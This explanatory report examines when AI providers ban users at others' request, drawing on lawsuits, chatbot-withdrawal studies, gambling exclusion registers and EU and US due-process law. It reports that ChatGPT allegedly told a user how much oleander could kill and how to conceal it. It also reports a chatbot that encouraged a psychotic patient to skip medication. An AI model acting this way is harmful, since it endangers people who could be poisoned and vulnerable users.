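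Chats can become public later in any case. OpenAI asked to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, citing privacy, the police investigation and the law on stored communications. IT之家 reports that Judge Jacqueline Corley allowed redactions only of tactical advice and living people. She noted that neither the Canadian police nor the provincial authorities had asked for secrecy.

### A ban after the alleged poisoning

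James Gates's lawsuit shows that a provider may be unable to establish much about a couple, even when it can read the chats. Gates became violently ill in 2025. According to his complaint, as Daily Pioneer reports it, he found a handwritten note in his wife's possession that September, or at least one he attributed to her, listing substances and doses, some marked "lethal". The note began with instructions to clear all conversations and log out of ChatGPT. He went to the police, and she faced charges of attempted murder and food contamination. Prosecutors dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

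Screenshots filed with the complaint reportedly show ChatGPT explaining how much oleander, a poisonous plant, could kill someone and how a person might hide it. But the wife had allegedly told the chatbot she was afraid her husband would feed her the leaves. A reviewer who believed her would have thought she was asking how to protect herself. If she had asked OpenAI to ban him before he asked it to ban her, her request might have looked as credible as his.

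Prosecutors had the power to search and question people but still could not prove what she intended. OpenAI's rules concern the use of its product, so it could have acted on a conversation about concealing poison without proving her intent or deciding which spouse was telling the truth. Such a conversation is a sounder basis for a ban than an accusation, because the company can read it for itself.

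OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. The news reports do not establish when it banned the user, or whether Gates had ever complained to the company, so the ban cannot serve as an example of a successful private request. If the ban came after Gates's illness, it could not have prevented the alleged poisoning, though it might have made another attempt slightly harder. The note also suggests that a provider planning to ban someone over possible violence should preserve the conversations first, because the ban will alert the user, who could then delete them.

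The courts may not examine any of this soon. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, date the complaint to October 14, several weeks earlier than the news reports do. They note that the legal group that filed it had already brought a dozen suits against OpenAI in California and expects the new suits to join the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

### Parents, guardians and worried relatives

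A relative's request, unlike a victim's, raises the question of whether the relative has any right to decide for the user. Parents of a young child mostly do, since they routinely decide which services their children use. A provider that closes a 13-year-old's account at a parent's request is doing roughly what a school or sports club would do, but it should still check that the requester is the parent. Some caution is sensible with older teenagers, because a 17-year-old may be using the chatbot to ask about abuse at home.

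Parental controls usually make a ban unnecessary. When OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, a parent who linked accounts could set hours when the teenager could not use ChatGPT and switch off features such as memory and voice. The controls work best in families whose members still talk to each other, because the teenager had to accept the link and could remove it, though the parent would be told. A determined teenager could also open a second account.

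A court-appointed guardian of an adult has authority only over the matters the court has assigned. In California, where the guardian is called a conservator, this does not automatically include control over the adult's phone calls, visitors or personal mail. A judge must specifically limit those rights. Conversations with a chatbot are not on that list, but they are similar enough to calls and mail that a provider should ask to see the court order and check what it covers. A certificate showing only that someone manages a relative's bank account should not be enough to remove that relative's access to ChatGPT.

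The decision to stop using an AI system belongs to the user if she is a competent adult, and her parents or spouse have no authority over it. A diagnosis does not change this, since many people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder can make their own decisions. A family might also ask for a ban because it objects to a daughter's politics, her plan to leave a religious community, or the chatbot's advice that she open her own bank account. A relative's report may still be a good reason for the provider to look for signs of crisis.

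For adults, OpenAI's alternative is the trusted contact feature, which it announced in April and described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published on May 7. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests how to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to examine the case within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm has come up and that it would be good to check in. The message does not quote the chats. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

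This protects privacy much better than letting relatives request bans, because the user chooses who hears about a crisis and what that person learns is strictly limited. But the feature covers only self-harm, so it would not send a message about a man who tells ChatGPT that he intends to hurt his neighbour, or one who merely believes he has cured sleep apnea. The contact receives messages but has no corresponding way to tell OpenAI that the user has stopped eating. Someone who trusts only the chatbot is also unlikely to nominate his mother as a contact, or may remove her just as he becomes ill.

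OpenAI could extend the idea by letting users, while they are well, authorise their contact to pause their account during a crisis. The contact would then be enforcing the user's own decision. Some psychiatric patients already sign similar advance instructions about their treatment. This wouldn't help people who never sign up, and the provider would have to decide what to do when a user in a crisis demands to cancel the authorisation.

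### What losing access does to someone in crisis

Relatives often assume that a person in a delusional state would improve without the chatbot. Psychiatrists interviewed by TIME largely agree and advise people to stop using it during a crisis, although one warned that the loss can feel like a breakup or a bereavement. But agreeing to stop, with someone there to help, is different from suddenly being locked out of an account.

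Removing the chatbot may not treat a person's delusion if the chatbot wasn't causing it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The reports mostly describe people whose symptoms appeared during heavy use, but someone who is becoming manic may start talking to a chatbot all night because he can no longer sleep.

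The largest study of abrupt loss covers changes to whole services. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company closed, restricted or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, they had enough data to examine posts in related Reddit communities. They used language-classification software to compare each community's posts before and after the change, and tracked unrelated communities to account for wider trends.

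When the change took effect, the odds that a post contained suicidal language rose by 11.5% on average, and the odds of anxious language rose by 10.1%. The 11.5% increase is small in absolute terms. If 20 posts in 1,000 contained suicidal language before the change, about 22 would afterwards. The margin of error for suicidal language included a slight fall. The rise was much larger when the company removed something the relationship depended on than when it only changed the quality of the conversation. Loneliness increased more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. Stress rose at first, then gradually eased.

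These results are a reason for caution about sudden bans, but they do not measure the danger to a banned person. The software counted language in posts, so it could not detect suicide attempts, and different people may have been posting after the change. The researchers chose many of the events because users had complained about them. Most importantly, these users could discuss the loss of their companion with thousands of others who had lost theirs at the same time, whereas a banned person loses it alone and may see the ban as punishment or proof of a conspiracy.

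In a survey summarised by Do and colleagues, most of the 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down with about a week's notice, experienced the loss as something like a death, and many tried to rebuild their companion on another service. In a separate experiment, warning people before ending an immersive conversation reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those most attached to the AI. A provider acting on an urgent complaint often cannot warn the user first, because a harasser could use that time to do more harm. It could at least explain the ban clearly, let the user keep his conversations and tell him where to find help. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how users describe losing AI companions, reports that no major platform had designed a way to end these relationships.

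*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying the users most endangered by a sudden loss of access, including those with suicidal thoughts, then withdrawing access more slowly and referring them to a human. The researchers think the risk may be especially high for people with a delusional attachment to the AI. Their proposal draws on what happens when therapists end treatment badly, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about AI. It also assumes an AI service designed for mental health. A six-week withdrawal from ChatGPT would be hard to justify for a stalker who was using it to write reports about his victim, because he could keep writing them during that time.

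Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Tech Justice Law Project, which represents a widow suing OpenAI, alleges that her husband, Joe, suffered withdrawal symptoms and a psychotic break when he tried to stop using ChatGPT at her urging. He was committed to hospital and later died. This is one side's account, and Joe was already seriously unwell when he tried to stop, so stopping may have contributed little to the psychotic break.

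People can also relapse after going back to a chatbot. *You're Not Crazy*, a psychiatric case report, describes a woman who resumed using ChatGPT after leaving hospital and became delusional again three months later. She had slept very little while travelling, and her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant, so the chatbot is only one of several possible causes.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a middle course. A 19-year-old with psychosis spent hours each day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that all chemicals were poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. He and his doctors agreed that he would keep using the chatbot, but only for short, supervised tasks, with the chat history deleted and memory turned off. He also joined an in-person support group and accepted a long-acting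 injection in place of daily tablets. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he became annoyed with the chatbot for misleading him.

The injection may well explain most of the improvement, and one patient's case is not enough to show that supervised use is safer than a ban. The case is useful because the patient took part in the decision. A provider could offer some of the same measures, such as switching off memory or limiting long sessions, when a relative's report and the user's own chats both suggest a crisis. But no company can supply the doctors or the support group. A relative worried about someone's mental state will usually do more good by getting professional help than by asking for a ban. In the United States, a relative as well as the person in crisis can call or text 988, the national crisis line, according to University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*.

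There appears to be no published study of people whom an AI provider has individually banned during a delusional or suicidal episode. The companies have the data to begin one, since they know whom they banned, who appealed and who tried to return. With suitable privacy protections, researchers could compare later emergencies among people who lost access suddenly and people who kept it with restrictions. Until someone does this, a provider that bans a person in crisis is guessing how the ban will affect that person. The guess is easier to justify when the person is using the service to torment someone else than when a relative simply believes the person would be better off without it.

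## What do gambling exclusion registers show?

Gambling regulators have years of experience with relatives who want someone kept away from a product. Several countries keep an exclusion register, a central list of people whom every licensed gambling company must turn away. Most people on these lists put themselves there, which is known as self-exclusion. But Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore also let other people request a gambler's exclusion, and a relative can get one without going to court.

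### How a register works

Self-exclusion originally meant signing a form at one casino asking its staff to refuse you entry, but you could still go to another. With a national register, a gambler enrols once and the law requires every licensed company to check the list.

To enrol, a gambler proves who he is and chooses how long the exclusion should last. When he tries to open an account or log in, the gambling company compares his details with the register and must refuse him if they match. Spelpaus, the Swedish register, uses the national identity number, which is much harder to change than an email address. GAMSTOP, the British register for online gambling, compares details such as name, date of birth and postcode, so an old address or a different spelling can prevent a match. In Germany the duty extends to pubs with slot machines. The landlord must check a customer's identity document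 and then the ban list before letting the customer play, according to *Verpflichtung zur OASIS-Anfrage* (2024), a notice from IHK Arnsberg, a local chamber of commerce.

Australia's register, BetStop, covers about 180 licensed betting companies, according to ACMA (2025), the regulator responsible for it. These companies may not open an account for a registered person, take bets from them or send them direct marketing (Australian Government, 2026).

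| Register | People excluded in mid-2026 | Length | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMSTOP (Great Britain, 2018) | 614,738 | Six months to five years | The person asks to leave after the chosen period |
| Spelpaus (Sweden, 2019) | Just under 138,000 | One month or more, or indefinite | Fixed periods end automatically, and an indefinite one lasts at least a year |
| BetStop (Australia, 2023) | 40,160 | Three months to life | On the chosen date, though some people cancel early |

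The British total comes from Gamstop (2026), the Swedish one from SoloAzar's *Swedish gambling market sees 5.1% growth with USD 776.88 million turnover* (2026) and the Australian one from ACMA's *BetStop* (2026). Another 25,270 Australians had finished or cancelled their exclusion.

A register is useful because of its minimum period. The gambler decides while he is calm and cannot reverse the decision later, when he wants to win back his losses. Many people choose the longest ban available. Of those who join GAMSTOP, 47% choose five years, according to SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling* (2026), and they can now have the ban renewed automatically. In Australia, 38% choose a lifetime ban. Some people on Cruks, the Dutch register, leave when their six months are over and immediately sign up again, which locks them in for another six, according to *Monitoringsrapportage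 online kansspelen* (2026) by Kansspelautoriteit, the Dutch gambling regulator.

### Germany lets the gambling company decide

The German register, OASIS, has a procedure for excluding someone else, called a *Fremdsperre*. Applicants do not have to be relatives of the person. They can send the form to the regional authority in Darmstadt, which runs the register, or to any gambling business connected to the register. Addiction counsellors can help with the form, according to an information sheet from PZVS (2025) in Berlin.

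The grounds for exclusion are broad. A gambling business must exclude someone if its staff's observations, a report from a third party or other concrete signs give it reason to believe that he is at risk of addiction, is too deeply in debt, is failing to meet his financial obligations or is staking sums out of proportion to his income or wealth. *Play by the rules* (Rock, 2025) quotes these grounds from the German states' 2012 gambling treaty, and the current treaty, in force since July 2021, keeps them in substance. The gambler must have a chance to comment before the business enters the ban. The ban lasts for at least a year and continues until he applies to have it lifted.

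A woman can therefore tell the manager of one amusement arcade that her husband has gambled away the rent, and the manager can exclude him from every arcade, casino and betting site in the country. This resembles an AI provider acting on a victim's email much more than a gun order does, because a private business weighs the complaint without a judge. But the manager at least knows what the husband looks like and how often he comes in, and loses a good customer by excluding him.

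OASIS, Germany's gambling exclusion register, lists around 367,000 active bans and processed more than 5.2 billion checks in 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *German gambling self-exclusion programme sees sharp rise in registrations*. The number of bans includes both those that gamblers chose and those that others requested, so it does not show how often relatives succeed in getting someone banned.

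### The Dutch regulator decides for itself

In the Netherlands, the gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, decides whether to put an unwilling gambler on Cruks, the national exclusion register. Gambling companies can only notify the regulator about a customer. A partner, relative or friend can apply to have someone excluded, as can a court-appointed administrator or mentor, who manages the affairs of someone who can't manage their own. The applicant has to give the regulator reasonable grounds to suspect that excessive gambling could harm the gambler or people close to him. An involuntary exclusion always lasts six months.

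The regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, tells the gambler about the request and lets him respond. It also points out that he can register voluntarily, which is quicker, and some people do. In the second half of 2025, 69% of completed cases ended with the gambler on the register, but that includes voluntary registrations, so the regulator imposed exclusions in fewer than 69% of cases. A gambler who agrees to register at that point is only partly a volunteer, since he knows the regulator may exclude him anyway. But he can choose how long the exclusion lasts, and he may be less inclined to fight it.

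Notifications from gambling companies succeeded more often than those from administrators and mentors, and applications from relatives and friends succeeded least often. This may be because betting sites have a record of every bet, while relatives may have only a few bank statements. Similarly, judges in Colorado granted far more petitions for gun orders from the police than from families.

Involuntary exclusion is rare. The regulator received 442 requests and notifications in the second half of 2025, up from 161 in the first half. Cruks contained 111,534 people on January 30, 2026, so even if all 442 cases had led to exclusion, they would have made up only 0.4% of the register. Six people objected to their exclusion in the second half of 2025, and the regulator rejected all four objections it decided. Four cases are too few to show whether the original decisions were sound, and the regulator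 was reviewing its own work.

The regulator suspects that requests from families rose partly because it had moved the form to the register's own website, where people could find it more easily. Most of the overall increase came from gambling companies. They must by law notify the regulator when a customer with a problem ignores their advice to register, yet they filed only 75 notifications in 2024. That was about 0.01% of online gamblers, although a separate study by the Kansspelautoriteit found that roughly 20% gamble in a way that puts them at moderate or high risk. Some of those customers presumably took the advice, and many never reached the point at which the duty applies, but the gap is still very large. Notifications increased after the regulator complained about how few it received.

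Like gambling companies, AI companies might be reluctant to turn away their heaviest users. Their incentive is somewhat weaker, because a gambler who cannot stop is extremely profitable, while someone who talks to a chatbot all night on a flat subscription may cost the company more than he pays. But AI companies also want to report more users and longer use, so they may still resist when a relative asks them to close an account.

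### Singapore holds a hearing

Singapore has the most developed procedure for families. A spouse, child, parent or sibling, including step-relatives and adoptive relatives, can apply for a family exclusion order. The order covers the country's two casinos, slot machine rooms in private clubs, and online betting accounts with Singapore Pools, the state-owned betting company. The National Council on Problem Gambling's *Apply Family Exclusion Order* suggests evidence such as pawn tickets, bank statements, letters from creditors and police reports on family violence.

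A committee of three hears the case, usually about two weeks after the application, and neither side may bring a lawyer. Singapore Statutes Online's *Casino Control Act 2006* (2006) requires the committee to apply the ordinary civil standard of proof, more likely than not. There must be a reasonable fear that the person's gambling will seriously harm his family. He must have gambled irresponsibly for at least three months, or for a shorter time in a particularly irresponsible way, and must seem likely to continue. The committee must also believe that the order would be in both his and his family's best interests.

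The gambler receives a summons and can object. If he ignores it without a good excuse, the committee can decide without him, though he can later apply to have the order set aside. He learns who applied for the order. This is probably tolerable when the applicant is his wife and he has spent her savings, since he would guess it was her anyway, but the same rule could endanger a stalking victim who applied.

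In an emergency, the committee can make a provisional order before the hearing, but only if it is satisfied that the gambler has already seriously harmed his family and that more harm is imminent. The order normally expires within 28 days and, like the full order, binds him only once he has been served with it.

A full order lasts as long as the committee specifies. To end it early, the gambler first needs permission from the council that oversees the scheme. The council may give permission only if his circumstances have changed substantially. It can require a clinical assessment, and it must also give the relative a chance to be heard.

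Singapore had 356,659 active exclusions at the end of 2023, of which 184,054 were voluntary exclusions from casinos, according to the Ministry of Social and Family Development's *Gambling and Problem Gambling Related Statistics*. Family orders made up less than 1% of active casino exclusions at the end of 2015, according to GGRAsia, a news site on the Asian casino industry, and no newer share appears to be available. The law also automatically excludes undischarged bankrupts and people on certain welfare programmes, even if nobody has accused them of gambling irresponsibly.

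Families can ask for a milder measure, a monthly limit on casino visits, but they rarely do. There were between three and 14 applications a year over roughly a decade, according to The Star's *New and stricter laws for gamblers and operators at Singapore casinos* (2024). Families who go as far as applying probably want the gambling to stop altogether.

Doe could not have used a procedure like Singapore's, because a former girlfriend is not on the list of eligible relatives. The list makes sense for gambling, since the gambler's household usually suffers the losses. It suits stalking less well, because the victim may have spent months trying to have no connection with the stalker.

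### How often excluded people still gamble

The best-known figures come from Swedish surveys by the psychiatrist Anders Håkansson and colleagues. Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) questioned 997 online gamblers from a commercial web panel. Of those who had used Spelpaus, 38% said they had gambled while excluded. In a repeat survey published in 2023, Håkansson and Komzia found that such breaches were still common.

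The 38% figure could be too high or too low. It comes from a small group, because only a minority of the sample had ever excluded themselves. People who join web panels may differ from other gamblers, and some respondents will not admit to a breach or will misremember when it happened. A survey of people who gamble online also tends to miss anyone who signed up to Spelpaus and then stopped gambling, which would make the register look less effective than it is.

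Sweden's gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, asked gamblers in 2025 why they used sites without a Swedish licence. Its report *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) lists being or having been on the exclusion register, Spelpaus, among the main reasons, along with hoping for better odds and wanting games that licensed companies don't offer. The regulator estimates that licensed companies had 84% of the competitive market. The answers don't show what share of excluded people use unlicensed sites, and most people on the register may never try.

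Dutch estimates suggest that a small group of gamblers who use illegal sites accounts for a large share of losses. The Kansspelautoriteit estimates that in an average month 480,000 people gambled only on legal sites, 20,000 on both legal and illegal ones, and 30,000 only on illegal ones. Illegal sites took about 47% of the money that gamblers lost. This would fit if the heaviest gamblers were the most likely to use illegal sites, some of them because Cruks had shut them out. Both estimates are shaky. The numbers of people come from a panel with about 300 online gamblers, so the figures for the smaller groups may be based on only a few dozen people, and the regulator has to infer the losses from Google searches.

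Excluded people sometimes get through at licensed companies too. In 2026 the Australian regulator found that Tabcorp and five smaller betting companies had broken the rules protecting people on BetStop, and it fined Tabcorp A$112,680, according to The Straight's *Bookie warned over BetStop breach as self-exclusion numbers grow* (2026). In Singapore, government auditors found 79 Singapore Pools accounts that should have been closed because their holders were excluded. Thirty-two of the holders had placed 1,358 bets worth S$75,800. System faults had kept some excluded people from being flagged, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Gambling Regulatory Authority of Singapore investigation outcomes and regulatory actions* (2026). These numbers are small beside the hundreds of thousands of exclusions. Auditors could count the bets exactly because they went through a licensed company, and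 nobody can audit an illegal site in the same way.

Other people gamble where their exclusion does not apply. Faisal Manap (2022), in *COS 2022*, told Singapore's parliament about a woman who had excluded herself and had also been excluded by her family. She kept spending thousands of dollars at Singapore Pools betting shops, which neither exclusion covered. The minister had already declined to extend the exclusions to the shops, partly because this might push gamblers towards illegal bookmakers. Family exclusion orders still cover only Singapore Pools' online accounts.

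Official reviews do not fill the gap in the evidence. *Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2026) relied heavily on meetings and submissions, including accounts from people on the register. Such accounts can reveal faults in the service, but people who volunteer to speak to a government reviewer are unlikely to be typical of the 65,000 who had registered by June 2026.

### Volunteers and everyone else

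Almost all of this evidence concerns people who asked to be excluded. Exclusion helps someone who wants to stop gambling because it delays him, and the urge may pass before he finds an unlicensed site and works out how to pay it. A man whose wife had him excluded may not want to stop, and he can start looking for another site the same evening.

No study appears to have measured how often people keep gambling after being excluded at a relative's request. In one survey, more than a third of people who had excluded themselves found a way round the ban, so it would be surprising if people excluded against their will complied more often. An involuntary exclusion could still save a family some money, especially where continuing to gamble means making a long journey or using an illegal site that may not pay out. In Singapore, excluded people who gamble also risk penalties. Police and regulators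 can investigate them as well as the company, and the 32 people who placed bets through Singapore Pools are under investigation.

Relatives also make little use of these procedures, although gambling problems are common. Some may not know the procedures exist. Others may fear the gambler's anger or find the paperwork too much, and many families probably persuade the gambler to sign up voluntarily. If an AI company opened a similar channel, the number of requests may not show how many families are in trouble.

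### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

Gambling regulators can enforce an exclusion register because they decide who may offer gambling. In December 2025 the Netherlands had 31 licensed online gambling companies, and any of them could lose its licence for ignoring Cruks, the national exclusion register. An AI company does not generally need a licence to offer a chatbot, so no regulator has the same power over it. AI companies also have no shared list of excluded users to check.

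Gambling companies also have to know who their customers are, because the law requires them to verify ages and screen for money laundering. Checking one more list adds little work. Many people use chatbots with only an email address, and some services do not require one.

Gambling is also easier to do without than an AI system. A man excluded from every casino in Germany loses a pastime, and perhaps some friends, but he can still do his job and write letters. A disabled person excluded from an AI system can lose the program they use to write letters. A committee deciding on a gambling ban can reasonably ask whether the ban is in the gambler's own interests. It usually is for someone who is losing the family's rent. The answer is much less predictable when the ban is from a chatbot and the person uses it for work but also spends half the night discussing a conspiracy theory with it.

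Gambling harm also leaves records, such as pawn tickets and bank statements, which a committee can assess without deciding what the gambler was thinking. Doe's case had written reports, but the claim that ChatGPT made her former partner more dangerous depended on thousands of hours of conversation and on his state of mind. A provider could therefore find the harm harder to assess, even if it copied Singapore's hearing exactly.

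Singapore's monthly limit on casino visits may transfer to AI systems better than its ban. A provider could cap the hours a person spends with a chatbot each month. This would address a relative's worry about obsessive use, but it would do little for a stalking victim, since the stalker can produce a dozen reports about her in one afternoon.

### Self-exclusion from a chatbot

No major AI provider appears to offer adults a self-exclusion that they cannot immediately undo. A user can delete an account but can usually open another. ChatGPT may suggest a break during a long session, but the user can dismiss the suggestion with a click. The hours that OpenAI lets parents set for teenagers are closer to a binding restriction, though the parent controls them. Adults who want to keep themselves out have to rely on website-blocking software or a friend who changes the password.

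A voluntary lock would be far easier to justify than a ban at someone else's request. Nobody would have to read the user's conversations to check whether an accuser was lying. The lock would also raise few free speech concerns, because the user, not a court, chooses it. The provider would need less proof of identity, because a user who wants the lock to work can list his other email addresses, phone number and payment card. He could still get back in with a new email address, but he would have to decide to break his own rule.

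A controlling husband who knows his wife's password could enrol her in the lock, so the provider should ask for confirmation through a second channel and offer a way to report a false enrolment. The first lock should probably last days or weeks, not the six months that GAMSTOP and Cruks require, since nobody has tested the effect and some people become distressed when they suddenly lose a chatbot they are attached to. The provider could also limit the lock to the kind of use that causes trouble, such as long personal conversations after midnight.

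Such a lock would not have helped Doe, because the man she accuses believed ChatGPT was the only reliable judge of his sanity. But it might help people who recognise the danger while they are well. A woman leaving hospital after a psychotic episode could lock herself out for her first months at home, and her relatives could encourage her without having to persuade a company that they know better than she does. The provider could count how many people tried to return early, which would be better evidence than a survey.

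## What safeguards does the excluded person need?

A person who loses access to an AI system at the request of a court, victim or relative may have done nothing wrong and, unlike a gambler who joins an exclusion register, may not know the reason. Whether they have a right to an explanation, a chance to respond and a new decision depends on who excluded them and where they live.

### What courts and companies owe the user

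The Fourteenth Amendment forbids US states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Like the First Amendment, it binds a judge who orders OpenAI to ban someone, but not OpenAI when it acts on its own. Prager University, a conservative media organisation, argued that YouTube had become so important to public debate that the Constitution should bind it too. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2020, because a private company does not become part of the government by hosting public speech.

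A user banned by a company has to rely mainly on his contract with it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow it to close an account if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user broke its rules, that the law requires it, or that his use of the service could harm anyone. The last ground helps a stalking victim because it covers harm to strangers, but the harm has to come from his use of the service. The reports on Doe would meet that condition, though the voicemail about her legs would not on its own.

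A European user can sue OpenAI in their local courts under local law. OpenAI's terms for most other countries, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, let it close an account for breaking the rules without promising to be reasonable or objective. Davidson and colleagues note that xAI sends disputes to Texas and DeepSeek to Hangzhou. Even in Europe, people who use ChatGPT for business get less protection, because OpenAI excludes compensation for their lost profits and caps the rest at a year's fees or $100, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. A translator who loses a month's income to a mistaken ban might recover only the price of the subscription.

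EU consumer law can override the contract. A court may find a term unfair if it lets the company, but not the consumer, end the contract at will, or if it lets the company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when there are no serious grounds. A credible threat to a former partner would be a serious ground, but an accusation without evidence might not be. EU data protection law also lets a banned user ask for the personal data a company holds on him, including what it knows about where the data came from. The company can withhold details to protect other people, as it would need to do with a letter from a stalking victim.

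### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account (Article 17). The statement must set out the facts, the rule the user broke, any use of automation, and how the user can challenge the decision. It should identify the person who complained only where this is strictly necessary.

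Article 17 has a gap that affects bans made at someone else's request. It applies when a company acts because information the user provided is illegal or breaks its terms, according to *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, Prighter's online copy of that part of the Act. A man banned for what he typed into ChatGPT would be entitled to reasons, but he might not be if OpenAI banned him solely because of a police report and some voicemails. He would need the explanation more in the second case, because he could not work out the reason by rereading his chats.

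Articles 20, 21 and 23 bind only online platforms, which also distribute users' content to the public. Under Article 20, a platform must accept free complaints for at least six months after its decision, and may not leave the answer to software alone. A victim whose notice the platform rejected can use the same procedure. Article 21 lets either of them take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the user pays little or nothing, and he can still go to court at any stage, as Ireland's media regulator explains in Coimisiún na Meán's *How can I dispute a platform decision?*

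Few complaints reach an outside body. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms decided 45.3 million internal complaints, but users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the platforms' official reports. The platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision. Some of those losses may reflect missing evidence more than bad decisions. Appeals Centre Europe complains in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of disputes over account suspensions, platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed to review the decision independently.

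Article 23 covers people who abuse these procedures. As Prighter reproduces it, a platform must warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices or complaints, and then stop processing their submissions for a reasonable period. Platforms use this power almost entirely against people who contest the platforms' decisions. In the same six months, the largest platforms imposed more than 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints, nearly all on YouTube, and 438 for unfounded notices. Like Anthropic's rule on unfounded reports, Article 23 does little to stop someone who submits a single, carefully written false report.

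### Which AI services does the Act cover?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks from the service, including risks to users' fundamental rights, by January 2027. It does not by itself give banned users a right of appeal.

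The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 30, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that ordinary chats do not necessarily search the web, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

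A user's rights may therefore depend on which part of the product he used. OpenAI stores his conversations, which looks like hosting, so Article 17 probably applies. But a private conversation does not reach the public, so Articles 20, 21 and 23 probably do not apply to it. They fit much better with the catalogue of GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish for others. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI lists both the chat and the catalogue among the services the letter covers, but promises the Article 20 procedure only for "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as falling within the Act. No court appears to have decided which parts of these products each article covers.

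If Doe's former partner had lived in Berlin, he would have had a fairly good claim to be given reasons for his ban, but a doubtful claim to an outside review. He might also have struggled to find a reviewer. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports that Appeals Centre Europe received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, but the centre is certified to handle disputes about the rules of social media platforms.

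OpenAI accepts appeals from everyone, but its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may" explain its reasons and "may" reassess the decision. That wording would give someone a weak basis for claiming that OpenAI had treated them unfairly.

### How much procedure is enough?

George Eldridge lost his US disability benefits in 1972 after officials reviewed his medical file and concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing but could not have a hearing before the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that this was enough. It weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Eldridge could still have a full hearing later, and would receive the payments he had missed if he won.

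The original test has no obvious place for a victim. *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) is a better guide when one private person asks a judge to act against another. A man suing Brian Doehr over an alleged assault had used a short sworn statement to persuade a judge to tie up Doehr's home as security, without telling Doehr. In weighing the interests against Doehr's, the Supreme Court gave the most weight to those of the person seeking the order, but it still ruled for Doehr. It found one man's account of a fight too unreliable and saw no sign that Doehr was about to sell the house. A stalking victim can more easily show that her case is urgent, but her sworn statement may be just as one-sided.

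A provider is free to use the same test. A suspension of a few days does most users little harm, provided they can still download their work. The risk of error is high because the provider has heard only the requester, and a reply from the user would reduce it. But waiting for the reply could expose a victim to more harassment. It therefore makes sense to suspend first and ask for the user's side immediately afterwards, as long as the complaint is specific and something in the chats supports it.

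A permanent ban justifies a fuller procedure than a suspension. The user could lose a tool he needs throughout his career, and the victim no longer depends on a quick decision, because the suspension can stay in place while the provider investigates. A large provider can also afford the cost, which is the remaining objection. With 10,000 complaints a year, two more hours on each would occupy about ten full-time employees. That would be enough to consider a reply from the user and have someone who had no part in the suspension make the decision.

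A chance to reply in writing may not be enough. The Supreme Court accepted written replies in Eldridge's case partly because the decision depended on medical reports. A stalking complaint often depends on which of two people one believes, so the reviewer should be able to question both. Speed also matters, because a suspension meant to be brief can drag on. OpenAI aims to review reports and appeals within 10 business days, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page, but allows more time for complex cases, which would probably include a contested stalking complaint.

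### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than most of its competitors do. The latest figures in the table come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Anthropic (2025) and the company's report on the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
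| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. The totals do not show why bans rose steeply afterwards, or why appeals began to succeed three times as often. They also include accounts from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so they provide very little information about people whom a victim or relative has accused.

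OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data and reports of child abuse material, but gives no total for bans or appeals. The company's EU data cover account restrictions, but OpenAI records warnings there as suspensions, so adding up the suspensions gives too high a number.

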